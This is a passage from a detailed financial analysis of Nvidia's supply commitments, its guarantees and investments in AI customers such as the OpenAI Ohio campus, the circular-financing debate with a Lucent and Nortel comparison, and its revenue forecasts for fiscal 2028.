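| 30% of all remaining commitments are worthless | $106 | 52.1% | $220 |

The lost sales reduce profit more than the unwanted parts do. They cut gross profit by $161 billion, while the largest charge in the table is $106 billion. Even after that charge, Nvidia would make $220 billion, compared with about $277 billion in fiscal 2027. If only that year's surplus were at risk, sales would have to fall about 66% below plan before Nvidia made an operating loss.

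The $106 billion charge would still equal about 80% of an average quarter's revenue in the reduced year, a larger share than Cisco's. Nvidia would have to take the charge if it decided the shortfall was permanent, because accounting rules would require it to recognise the losses on later years' firm orders immediately.

The assumption that Nvidia has already committed to buying all of the year's parts may be too pessimistic. As of July, $87 billion of its commitments were due in fiscal 2028, much less than the $143 billion that the reduced sales would use. Any surplus that year would depend on how much of the commitments signed since July is also due then. If most of them are for fiscal 2029 and later, Nvidia could respond to weak sales in fiscal 2028 by ordering less, and the risk would move to the following years.

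Parts for one generation of systems may not fit the next, so it matters how quickly Nvidia uses them. The $353 billion of parts would last about 21 months from the end of January 2027 at the planned rate, or about 30 months at a rate 30% lower. Nvidia releases new systems roughly once a year, so the slower rate would leave it with more parts designed for machines that customers no longer wanted. Ordinary memory would stay useful the longest.

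The assumption about prices is too generous. A shortfall this large would probably end the shortage, making it harder for Nvidia to keep its current prices. A 10% price cut on the lower sales would reduce operating income by another $52 billion, almost as much as writing off the year's entire surplus.

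## Nvidia's guarantees and investments in its customers

Some of the customers Nvidia expects to use these parts can't easily finance them, or the buildings to house them, on their own credit. Nvidia guarantees their rent, promises to rent computing from them, leases data centres that it plans to pass on to others, and buys shares in AI laboratories and cloud companies.

The table gives the balances, in billions of dollars, at the end of July from the quarterly report Nvidia (2026) filed in August. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantees in August but included them in its July total.

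| Form of support | Balance | What Nvidia has promised or bought |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for AI cloud companies | $3.5 | To cover their data centre leases if they default |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio campus | $105.0 | To cover part of the rent and power costs if OpenAI defaults |
| AI cloud agreements | $36 | To rent capacity that AI cloud companies can't sell to others |
| Leases for third parties | $20 | To rent data centres that it expects to hand over to others |
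| Cloud service agreements | $29 | To rent computing for its own research |
| Shares held | $99 | Stakes in listed and private companies |
| Shares promised | $25 | Further investments, subject to conditions |

The sum of these lines would be a poor measure of Nvidia's risk because the guarantees may never cost it anything, the research contracts pay for computing that it uses, and the shares could rise in value. Nvidia had also signed $25 billion of leases for its own engineering work rather than to support customers.

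The overdue October 10-Q should update each balance. Nvidia has already published the new maximum for guarantees, $118 billion. Subtracting the supply commitments from Shilov's $540 billion total leaves about $150 billion for cloud contracts, leases, promised share purchases and capital spending, compared with $143 billion in July.

### Guarantees and the November conditions

Before a company can install AI computers, it needs land, an electricity supply and a building, which the industry calls "land, power and shell". A developer usually borrows to build the site and repays the loan from the tenant's rent. If the tenant is a young company with a weak credit rating, lenders may refuse the loan or charge a high interest rate. When Nvidia guarantees the rent, lenders can rely on Nvidia's credit as well as the tenant's.

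Nvidia's exposure under its $3.5 billion of guarantees for AI cloud companies falls as those companies pay their landlords over five to seven years. The companies have also put $712 million in an escrow account to cover part of any loss.

The maximum Nvidia guaranteed was $9.5 billion, or about 9%, higher in October than in July, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). The Ohio cap was still $105 billion, so guarantees for other projects almost quadrupled, from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion.

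Nvidia had made no payments under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). It would have to pay only if a partner defaulted and the contract's other conditions were met.

In November Colette Kress described some of the conditions on these guarantees. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026), OpenAI gets the benefit of Nvidia's guarantee only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computers are under way. Kress was probably explaining the existing terms, not reducing Nvidia's exposure. In the July filing, the Ohio guarantees already depended on finished buildings, which require money, land and power. The published maximum also rose that quarter.

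Projects can still depend on Nvidia's guarantees to raise money before the conditions are met. A bank can lend today because it knows that the guarantee will take effect when the building opens. The conditions mainly protect Nvidia from paying for sites that never get built.

### Renting computing back from customers

Nvidia introduced its AI cloud agreements in the July quarter. Under these agreements, a cloud company buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity from it, typically for six years. The cloud company can withdraw the capacity and sell it to someone else at a better price, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. In some cases Nvidia also receives a share of the revenue from that sale.

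Suppose a cloud company builds a data centre and Nvidia agrees to pay $10 million a month for its capacity. If an AI start-up offers $14 million, the cloud company can accept and Nvidia pays nothing. If rents fall and the best outside offer is $6 million, the cloud company can still charge Nvidia $10 million. Nvidia then has to use the capacity itself or resell it at a loss of about $4 million a month. The agreement works like insurance against a fall in rents, and the cloud company can show it to lenders when it borrows to buy the systems.

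The first $6 billion of the $36 billion falls due in fiscal 2028 and is less than 1% of the revenue Nvidia forecasts for that year. Nvidia could easily afford the payments, but it would have to make them when computing was cheap and plentiful, which is also when its sales would be weakest.

The $29 billion of cloud service agreements is different because Nvidia wants the computing for its own work, including its open AI models and software for self-driving cars. Much of the money may still go to cloud companies that buy its processors. About $8 billion is due in fiscal 2028, so even if those companies spent all of it on Nvidia's products, it would add only about 1% to Nvidia's revenue.

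Nvidia's leases for third parties run for about 15 years and should begin in fiscal 2028 and 2029. Nvidia is the tenant until it finds another company to take over the lease, and it may have to pay rent for longer than planned if finding one takes time.

Nvidia also extends credit by giving some customers longer to pay. Buyers with investment-grade ratings may get 90 days to a year for large projects. Tunguz calculated that the average time Nvidia waited for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and it was about 64 days based on the October figures. Customers' unpaid bills rose 55% in the July quarter, from the $40.7 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for April. Tunguz gave the increase as 64%, but that was the rise since January.

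Tunguz expects smaller customers with weaker finances to need more of this credit. But Nvidia attributed July's increase to investment-grade customers, so the increase is weak evidence that the company was lending to buyers who couldn't borrow elsewhere.

### Shares in laboratories and cloud companies

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its stakes in listed companies grew from $17.7 billion in January to $47.7 billion in July. The remaining $51 billion or so of the $99 billion is in private companies and funds. Nvidia transferred $12.3 billion out of the private category in the July quarter, mainly because companies it had invested in went public.

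Gains on shares in other companies added $23.7 billion to Nvidia's profit before tax in the first half, or 17% of the total, and most were on shares it hadn't sold. Nvidia couldn't have sold all of these shares quickly, because at least $36.9 billion of the listed shares it held were under lock-up agreements, which prevent an investor from selling for a set period.

If an AI laboratory fails, its lenders have the first claim on whatever is left, and shareholders usually get nothing. If the laboratory became much more valuable, Nvidia would share in the gains as a shareholder but not as a lender or guarantor.

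### The Ohio campus, step by step

Almost nine-tenths of Nvidia's guarantees cover one project, a campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. The developer is SB Energy, an energy and infrastructure company backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank. SB Energy's affiliates will build nine data centres with a combined 4.25 gigawatts of power for computers and lease them to an affiliate of OpenAI.

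The arrangement should work as follows:

1. SB Energy's affiliates secure the land and power, raise money and build the first data centre. Nvidia's guarantee generally hasn't taken effect yet, so they and their lenders bear the risk of delays.
2. When the building is ready, OpenAI's 20-year lease begins, and so does Nvidia's guarantee for that building. Nvidia expects this to happen in fiscal 2029, which runs from early 2028 to early 2029.
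3. OpenAI pays for rent and power, and Nvidia's exposure falls as it does so.
4. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia can take over the lease, require the landlord to look for another tenant, begin a sale or pursue other remedies.
5. Nvidia covers the guaranteed part of any shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse it for certain losses, although a company that can't pay its rent may not be able to do that either.
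6. The guarantee ends when the lease does, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia is therefore guaranteeing the tenant's obligations. It would not have to pay just because SB Energy failed to repay a construction loan, although Technopolis News describes Nvidia's support as loan guarantees.

Accounts of what the guarantee covers also differ. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, wrote that it protects the value of the data centres, not OpenAI's rent. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center* describes the contract as a "residual value guaranty" that covers construction, power and transmission costs. Nvidia, however, says in its filing that the guarantees are limited to "defined portions of lease and power payments".

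The descriptions are compatible if Nvidia guarantees the landlord a certain amount after a default, whether it comes from a new tenant, a buyer or Nvidia. The value of the buildings would then determine how much of OpenAI's missed payments Nvidia has to cover. Dina's distinction is useful, but it does not mean that Nvidia has no exposure to OpenAI's rent.

Nvidia's guarantees for the nine buildings average $11.7 billion per building. If a guarantee of that size fell evenly to zero over 20 years, $8.75 billion would remain after five. If OpenAI defaulted then and a replacement tenant's payments covered 60% of the remaining amount, Nvidia would owe the other 40%, or $3.5 billion, for that building.

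Nvidia's exposure will probably never reach $105 billion, because the guarantees on the first buildings will start to shrink before the last buildings open. If a building opened every six months and each guarantee shrank evenly, the peak would be about $95 billion.

*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia first considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion, then cut the figure to less than $120 billion. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts on the site. At the same amount per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total to $199 billion. Nvidia has no obligation to use the option, but it may later guarantee some of the amount it cut.

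In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. At Kress's figure of $40 billion a gigawatt, equipping it once would bring Nvidia about $170 billion in revenue and, at a gross margin of 72.5%, $123 billion in gross profit, which is more than the maximum guarantee. But OpenAI might have bought much of this equipment anyway, so Nvidia's gain from the deal is only the additional business, including orders that might otherwise have gone to competitors or to OpenAI's own chips.

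The main danger is that OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak. Other tenants would then be hard to find, and the buildings would be worth less. Nvidia would have to pay more under the guarantee while its shares in AI companies were losing value and its own sales were falling. Lenders call this wrong-way risk. It makes the guarantee more dangerous than one covering 20 years of rent on a warehouse whose value has little to do with Nvidia's business.

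### The circular financing argument

Critics call these arrangements circular financing. They argue that Nvidia gives customers money or credit, the customers spend it on Nvidia's products, and the resulting revenue overstates demand for AI computing.

Nvidia acknowledges that it finances customers. In its July filing, it wrote that AI cloud companies and model makers have strong demand but can't get long-term contracts and investment-grade financing on the scale they need. So at least some of their projects would be smaller or slower without Nvidia's help.

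The share of the money that comes back to Nvidia is less certain. An AI laboratory that sells shares to Nvidia can spend the proceeds on salaries, electricity or other companies' chips. A guarantee gives the customer no cash but makes borrowing easier. AI cloud agreements have the closest link to sales because signing one involves buying Nvidia's systems. The Ohio guarantees will also tie OpenAI's purchases to Nvidia, but the first building won't open until 2028 at the earliest, so these guarantees account for little or none of the October quarter's revenue.

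In a simplified example, Nvidia buys $100 of shares in a laboratory, which spends the money on renting computers from a cloud company. The cloud company then spends the $100 on Nvidia's racks. Nvidia records $100 of revenue and, at a 72.5% margin, $72.50 of gross profit. It has its $100 back, has paid $27.50 for parts and owns the shares.

If the laboratory later fails, Nvidia loses the $100 of shares. Its total loss before tax is $27.50, because it has in effect given away a machine that cost $27.50 to make. But the $72.50 profit appears in operating income, while the $100 loss appears below it, with other investment losses, and is excluded from non-GAAP earnings. The measures that investors use to judge the core business would therefore show a profit on a transaction that lost money.

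Nvidia's guarantees and investments don't make its revenue false, because it delivers real machines and accounting rules allow it to own shares in its customers. Whether demand is overstated depends on how much those customers would have bought without the support.

If the customers Nvidia supported had dropped out during the shortage of late 2026, other buyers would probably have taken most of their equipment. The support mostly affected who received the machines. On this view, the October quarter's revenue would have been lower without the support, but by much less than the supported customers spent.

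That defence depends on where the other customers get their money. Cloud companies may want more racks because laboratories are paying high rents, and laboratories may be able to pay those rents because investors, including Nvidia, have bought their shares. A shortage doesn't prove that demand is independent of Nvidia's funding if Nvidia provides part of the money behind it. Revenue from the laboratories' own users would be better evidence, because it doesn't come from Nvidia or other investors.

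The argument is also stronger for future sales than for past ones. A customer that bought racks with Nvidia's help in 2026 will need new funding to buy more in 2028. If investors refused to provide it, Nvidia would have to increase its support or lose the orders.

### How much revenue depends on the support

Nvidia does not disclose its sales to customers it supports. It expects large cloud companies and other investment-grade customers to arrange their own sites, so most direct purchases by supported companies should fall in the AI clouds, industrial and enterprise group. That group includes governments, ordinary companies and AI cloud companies that rent capacity to hyperscalers. It provided $47.5 billion in the October quarter, or 41% of revenue, which is a generous upper limit for direct purchases by supported companies.

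The limit leaves out demand from laboratories that rent from hyperscalers. Nvidia estimated in its July filing that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from its customers. OpenAI uses the same phrase to describe itself.

Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies in the first half, equal to 24% of its revenue in the period. Jensen Huang's cost estimate implies that two-thirds of spending on data centres goes to Nvidia. If the companies had spent all the money they received on data centres in the same six months, about $28 billion would have come back to Nvidia, or 16% of its revenue. The true share was probably lower, because some of the money went to companies that don't buy AI systems and some was still unspent.

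The AI cloud agreements may support about another $24 billion of sales. This assumes that the $36 billion of rent Nvidia has promised would exactly cover the cost of the data centres, and that two-thirds of that cost goes on Nvidia's equipment. If customers bought all of that equipment in the July and October quarters, it would equal 11% of Nvidia's revenue in those six months. Some deliveries will probably come later, which would lower the share. But if the promised rent covers only part of the data centres' cost, it could support more equipment sales.

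These estimates overlap and rest on rough assumptions. A reasonable range for the revenue connected to Nvidia's support is 10% to 25% of the October quarter's total, or about $12 billion to $29 billion. Nvidia would probably have lost less than that without the support, because of the shortage.

Kress estimated on the August earnings call that AI laboratories would provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business (Fortune, 2026). On the company's current growth forecast, that would be about $185 billion in fiscal 2028. AI cloud companies with other customers would add to the total, while laboratories that could raise the money without Nvidia would reduce the part that depends on Nvidia's support.

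### Nvidia's reply

Kress defended the investments on that call, saying she expected excellent returns from equipment sales, from growth in the number of companies using Nvidia's technology, and from the shares themselves. She added that "our risk is limited".

She also argued that Nvidia's platform is "fungible and durable", meaning that another customer can use the equipment if the first changes its plans. This is a good argument if one laboratory fails during a shortage, because the same rack can run models from many companies and a cloud provider could soon find another user. It is weaker if AI spending falls generally, because many companies would have spare machines at once.

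Nvidia's finances support Kress's claim about risk if it refers only to the money Nvidia has invested or promised. Operations generated $74.4 billion of cash in the first half of fiscal 2027, and at the end of July Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities against $33.4 billion of debt. If the $99 billion of shares it owns fell by 50%, Nvidia would lose about $50 billion. Payments for the Ohio campus couldn't begin until 2028 and would depend on how many buildings were open.

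The lost sales would cost more. If Nvidia lost the laboratories' one-quarter share of its fiscal 2028 revenue and nobody else bought the equipment, it would lose about $134 billion of gross profit in that year alone. It would also be left with parts it had promised to buy from suppliers. Its support for customers is therefore a small risk compared with its dependence on their continued growth.

Nvidia also wants other investors to take over more of the financing. In August it signed preliminary agreements with several large capital providers for platforms that could raise more than $500 billion over time. The providers would assess and fund projects independently. If outside investors risked that much of their own money, it would be good evidence that the projects made sense without Nvidia's backing.

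However, Nvidia may offer some of these projects "limited residual-value support", which would weaken the evidence. If it covered a tenth of $500 billion, it would take on $50 billion of new exposure. The agreements are preliminary and may never be finalized. In November, Kress said Nvidia would remain selective about future financing, according to International Business Times.

### Lucent and Nortel

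The usual comparison is with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, and its Canadian rival Nortel sold switches and fibre-optic equipment to new telephone and internet companies. Many of these customers had little revenue, so the manufacturers lent them money to buy the equipment. The loans helped the manufacturers report fast growth as long as the customers could keep raising money.

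Investors stopped funding the new companies in 2000 and 2001, and many went bankrupt. One was Winstar, a wireless internet provider to which Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion. The manufacturers lost money on the loans and lost the customers. Lucent's annual revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002, and Nortel's fell by about two-thirds.

The table compares the maximum support each company had promised with its annual revenue, in billions of dollars. Nvidia's revenue is for fiscal 2027 and includes its forecast for the January quarter. The last row combines October's guarantees with July's balances for AI cloud agreements and third-party leases.

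| Company and type of support | Maximum support | Annual revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent, loans and guarantees, 2000 | $8 | $34 | 24% |
| Nortel, customer financing, 2000 | $3 | $30 | 10% |
| Nvidia, guarantees outside Ohio | $13 | $424 | 3% |
| Nvidia, all guarantees | $118 | $424 | 28% |
| Nvidia, guarantees, AI cloud agreements and third-party leases | $174 | $424 | 41% |

Nvidia's support is larger than Lucent's relative to sales if the Ohio campus counts in full, and much smaller if it doesn't. The Ohio guarantees can't cost anything until the buildings open, by which time Nvidia expects its revenue to be much higher. Lucent's customers were already borrowing to buy the equipment it reported as sales. These ratios exclude Nvidia's shareholdings, which have no close equivalent in the loans that Lucent and Nortel made.

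Nvidia is also much stronger financially than Lucent was. Lucent generated little cash even near the peak of the boom, so losses on its loans to customers soon threatened its ability to pay its own debts. Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s also went unused for years, whereas rents for Nvidia's older processors were rising in 2026.

A similar surplus is still possible. Telecoms companies ended up with too much capacity partly because new equipment could send far more data through each fibre. New AI processors likewise do more work per dollar and per unit of power. If demand for AI grows more slowly than the capacity of new machines, older ones could become idle.

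In some ways Nvidia is taking more risk than the telecoms manufacturers did. Lucent's loans typically ran for a few years and gave it a lender's claim if a customer went bankrupt. Nvidia's shares in its customers rank behind those companies' debts, and the Ohio guarantees could last until at least 2048 unless OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating first.

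## The forecasts for the next quarter and for fiscal 2028

Nvidia has promised so much to suppliers and customers because it expects its sales to keep growing quickly. In November 2026 it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the January quarter and growth of about 75% for fiscal 2028, which implies about $741 billion in revenue that year.

The quarterly forecast is firmer than the growth forecast. When Nvidia published it, three weeks of the quarter had passed, and customers had probably ordered most of what Nvidia would sell in the rest. The growth forecast covers sales up to 14 months away, including sales of machines whose parts don't exist yet. Nvidia also talks about "visibility" of future revenue, a term with no accounting definition. Its best-known visibility figure combined sales it had made with sales it expected.

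### The January quarter

Nvidia's guidance was 4% above the analysts' consensus of $125.1 billion that Wheatley reported. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) pointed out that even the low end of the range, $126.1 billion, was higher than analysts expected.

The quarter's 14th week accounts for most of the growth, though. Revenue would rise 12% from the October quarter, but average weekly revenue would rise only 4%, from $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. Over 13 weeks, the same weekly rate would bring in $120.7 billion. Analysts knew about the extra week from Nvidia's published calendar, so most had probably allowed for it in their forecasts.

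Growth of 4% would be a slowdown from 20% in the October quarter, but Nvidia usually sells more than it forecasts. The table compares its guidance with its results for three recent quarters and the July 2022 quarter, when demand for gaming chips collapsed. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Quarter ending | Guidance | Actual revenue | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | $8.1 | $6.7 | -17% |
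| October 2025 | $54.0 | $57.0 | +6% |
| January 2026 | $65.0 | $68.1 | +5% |
| October 2026 | $108.0 | $115.8 | +7% |

Nvidia gave a range of plus or minus 2% each time, and each result fell outside it, so the range is a poor measure of how wrong the forecast might be. In the three recent quarters Nvidia set its guidance low, and in 2022 it didn't predict the drop even though the quarter was already under way.

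If Nvidia beats its guidance for the January quarter by 5% to 7%, revenue will be $136 billion to $139 billion. Weekly sales would then grow by 9% to 12%, well below the recent pace. Limited supply is the most likely reason, since customers wanted more than Nvidia could deliver. Nvidia widened the guidance range for the quarter to plus or minus 3%, according to TechPowerUp's reprint of its release, which gives no reason for the change.

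### Checking the $500 billion of "visibility"

In November 2025, Colette Kress told analysts on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company had visibility of half a trillion dollars in Blackwell and Rubin revenue from the start of 2025 to the end of 2026. Fortune (2025) reported the full amount as spending over the next 14 months. But Nvidia had already sold about $130 billion of Data Center products since late January 2025, most of them Blackwell, so less than $400 billion remained for those 14 months.

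Nvidia appears to have met it. Data Center revenue was about $194 billion in fiscal 2026 and $272 billion in the following three quarters. If the January quarter goes as forecast, Nvidia will add about $83 billion by the end of December, for a total of about $549 billion. Perhaps $25 billion of this came from Hopper and other older products, leaving about $524 billion for Blackwell and Rubin, 5% more than Kress had described.

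This assumes that the $500 billion included networking. If it didn't, the matching sales come to only about $430 billion, and Nvidia fell short.

Nvidia later extended its outlook to $1 trillion over the three years to the end of 2027. On Nvidia's August 2026 call, the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon estimated that the new 70% growth forecast added about $200 billion to that. With the current forecast, Data Center revenue for the three years would be nearly $1.3 trillion. Nvidia's long-range figures have so far been too low, but it made all of them while demand was rising faster than expected, so it is hard to judge from them how quickly Nvidia would notice a fall in demand.

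### From 75% to $741 billion

Nvidia's revenue was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027. If it meets its guidance of $130.0 billion for the quarter ending in January, revenue for the year will be about $424 billion. Growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $741 billion.

The August forecast is harder to turn into dollars, because Nvidia forecast 70% growth without giving a revenue figure for fiscal 2027. Before that forecast, analysts expected revenue of roughly $570 billion in fiscal 2028, or 44% growth, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026), which implies a base of about $396 billion for fiscal 2027. But Nvidia's guidance for the October quarter, published the same day as the forecast, made that base out of date. With that guidance, the first three quarters came to $286 billion, and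 a January quarter of $120 billion to $126 billion would have brought the year to between $406 billion and $412 billion.

| Forecast for fiscal 2028 | Fiscal 2027 revenue (billions) | Growth | Fiscal 2028 revenue (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, before the August results | $396 | 44% | $570 |
| Nvidia in August, on the analysts' old base | $396 | 70% | $673 |
| Nvidia in August, on an updated base | $406 to $412 | 70% | $690 to $700 |
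| Nvidia in November | $424 | 75% | $741 |

On the updated base, Nvidia raised its forecast by between $41 billion and $51 billion. The higher growth rate accounts for $21 billion of this, which is 5% of $424 billion. The other $20 billion to $30 billion comes from the larger base, because Nvidia sold more in the October quarter than it had forecast and expected a stronger January quarter.

Fiscal 2028 has 52 weeks and fiscal 2027 has 53, so weekly revenue has to rise by 78% for annual revenue to rise by 75%. Weekly revenue would have to grow about 18% in each of the next four quarters, starting from the January quarter's rate. That is the low end of Nvidia's quarterly growth over the past year, when it was a much smaller company. The last of those quarters would bring in about $233 billion, twice as much as the October 2026 quarter.

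If weekly sales stayed at their January level for a year, fiscal 2028 revenue would be $483 billion. That would still be 14% more than in fiscal 2027, but most of the growth Nvidia has forecast depends on sales increases that haven't happened yet.

### The conditions Nvidia attached

Nvidia had never before given guidance a full year ahead. In August it called the 70% growth figure a "preliminary expectation" and a "supply-constrained outlook", and assumed no sales of data centre processors to China. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, read the figure as a limit set by supply, not a forecast of demand.

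Jensen Huang's answers on the call support that reading. He said Nvidia had enough supply for about 70% growth, perhaps slightly more, but that demand was much higher. In November the company said it had raised the forecast to 75% because demand was rising and suppliers were providing more support, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

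At the 100% growth that Kress took from customers' forecasts, revenue would be about $847 billion, $106 billion more than Nvidia's current forecast. If customers do intend to buy that much, they could cut their planned purchases by an eighth and Nvidia would still meet its forecast. But buyers often ask for more than they need during a shortage, so the real margin may be smaller.

Huang also said Nvidia had published a forecast so far ahead because customers, shareholders and suppliers were all committing money, and he wanted them to work from the same numbers. A memory maker that believes the forecast is more likely to add the capacity Nvidia needs to meet it. This gives Nvidia a reason to publish a number high enough to encourage investment, in addition to its usual reason to be cautious.

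Nvidia also has to introduce another product on time. It plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to Kerravala. A delay to Vera Rubin Ultra would matter less if customers kept buying Vera Rubin, as they did with Blackwell in the October quarter.

On 1 December Kress repeated the 75% forecast at a UBS conference. She said that demand still exceeded supply and that the forecast used the higher fiscal 2027 base, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

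### Can the hyperscalers pay?

According to an estimate Kress gave in August, the five largest hyperscalers will raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Such estimates have been rising. In November 2025, she put analysts' expectations for 2026 at roughly $600 billion, although that figure may have covered a slightly different group of companies.

Hyperscalers account for about 52% of Nvidia's revenue. At that share, they would buy about $220 billion of its products in fiscal 2027 and $385 billion in fiscal 2028. Those purchases would equal 28% of the capital spending expected for 2026 and 30% of that for 2027. The forecast therefore closely matches the spending estimates, with Nvidia's share of the spending rising slightly.

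It is less clear whether the companies can afford $1.3 trillion. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle generated roughly $600 billion of cash from their operations in 2025. If that grew by 25% a year, they would have about $940 billion in 2027 and would need to find another $360 billion, plus the money for any dividends or share buybacks. Most of them can borrow easily, but they would be relying on lenders more than they ever have.

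Amazon has made the most specific commitment. It is adding two million GPUs over eight quarters, from the October quarter of 2026 through the July quarter of 2028. If deliveries are even, a million will arrive in fiscal 2028. Those would bring Nvidia $54 billion at $54,000 each, the most a Blackwell GPU seems to bring in, or $100 billion at $100,000 each for Rubin GPUs. That is 7% to 13% of Nvidia's forecast for the year.

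The order is large compared with what Amazon now earns from AI. In July, chief executive Andy Jassy said the cloud division's AI business was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $25 billion, according to CFO Dive. If the whole order costs $200 billion and lasts five years, the equipment alone will cost Amazon $40 billion a year. Amazon is buying for customers it doesn't yet have or can't yet serve, though its AI revenue was more than doubling each year and could reach $40 billion soon.

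Kress offered cloud companies' backlogs as evidence that those customers exist. A backlog is the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. The industry's total rose from about $2 trillion in August to $2.5 trillion in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Projects 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth* (2026). This is better evidence than a spending plan because the customers have promised to pay. But they must also be able to pay, and some of the largest contracts are with AI laboratories that lose money.

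### OpenAI and Anthropic

Kress estimated in November that the major laboratories would provide about 15% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in 2026, or roughly $59 billion. Her August estimate for the laboratories that Nvidia supports comes to about $185 billion in fiscal 2028. The two groups of laboratories may not match exactly, but if they are close, sales linked to them would triple and provide about 40% of Nvidia's growth in fiscal 2028. The rest of the business would grow by 52%.

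Both of the largest AI laboratories have fast-growing revenue, but their spending commitments are much larger. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and it had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Those commitments are 13 times its annualised revenue and could make up as much as a third of the cloud industry's backlog. Its operating loss was only $567 million, so it was close to covering its costs at its current size.

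OpenAI was further from doing so. It had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

Huang's figure of $60 billion to build one gigawatt gives a rough yearly cost for each of the 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing that OpenAI plans to use through 2030:

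- $40 billion of Nvidia equipment, spread over five years, costs $8 billion a year.
- $20 billion of buildings and power equipment, spread over 20 years, costs $1 billion.
- Interest at 8% on an average debt of $30 billion costs $2.4 billion.
- Electricity costs about $0.6 billion.

The total is about $12 billion a year for each gigawatt, or $144 billion for all 12. OpenAI would need nearly three times its current revenue to pay for this computing alone. It has several years to reach that level, and its quarterly revenue almost tripled in the past year. But if its revenue stopped growing at $50 billion, it could not pay for half of the computing.

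Until their revenue catches up, the laboratories depend on investors. Kress reported that AI companies raised more than $400 billion of venture capital in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that they spend about 70% of the venture capital they raise on computing. OpenAI and Anthropic received 43% of all venture capital invested worldwide in that half, according to Crunchbase data reported by CFO Dive. A fairly small group of investors could therefore affect a large part of Nvidia's growth if they changed their minds.

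### Finding the power and the sites

Nvidia's revenue can grow by 75% with a much smaller increase in new data centre capacity, because each gigawatt now holds more expensive equipment. Its Data Center sales in fiscal 2027 should be about $393 billion. Most of this is Blackwell, at $25 billion a gigawatt, so that is about 15 gigawatts. With 75% growth, sales in fiscal 2028 would be about $689 billion. That is 17 gigawatts if it's all Vera Rubin, at $40 billion a gigawatt, or 20 gigawatts if a quarter of sales are still Blackwell.

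Customers would therefore need to find room for 15% to 30% more equipment, measured by electricity use, than the year before. They could put some of it in existing buildings by removing older machines. Huang expects revenue per gigawatt to keep rising with later generations, so each dollar of sales would require less power, but customers would have to finance more for each site.

Seventeen gigawatts running all year would use about 150 terawatt-hours, or between 3% and 4% of the electricity consumed in the United States. Customers outside the hyperscalers would need roughly 8 of the 17 gigawatts. AI cloud companies, the main builders in that group, expected to add about 5 gigawatts during 2026, bringing their combined total from about 3 to 8.

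Many American towns don't want data centres. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against Project Blue, a large data centre that residents feared would use too much water and electricity. The developer went ahead with plans to build outside the city limits. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June of that year.

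Votes like these are probably a bigger risk to later years than to fiscal 2028. Huang said customers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead, so developers must already have started most of the sites that will open in 2027. If a town rejects a new project now, the lost capacity is capacity that would have opened in 2028 or 2029. The more immediate risk is that sites already under construction will have to wait for a grid connection, transformers or electricians.

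To shorten installation work, Nvidia introduced a design in November for complete Vera Rubin installations that its partners build and test inside containers before delivery. It is also working with Australian companies on plans for up to 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2027. Opposition in American towns has less effect on projects abroad, although other countries have their own limits on land and power.

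### Whether rival chips take the growth

Google and Amazon design AI processors for their own data centres and also rent them to customers. Broadcom helps Google, OpenAI and others design theirs. AMD sells GPUs that compete directly with Nvidia's. All four are growing, and the two laboratories that matter most to Nvidia's forecast also buy from its rivals.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced plans for 6 gigawatts of AMD processors and 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom. With 12 gigawatts from Nvidia, the total is 28, and Nvidia would supply less than half. The same month, Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's processors. Its $895 billion of commitments therefore include computing that competes with Nvidia's.

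If the hyperscalers moved 5% of their expected $1.3 trillion in spending from Nvidia's chips to others, Nvidia would lose $65 billion of revenue, and its growth in fiscal 2028 would fall from 75% to 60%.

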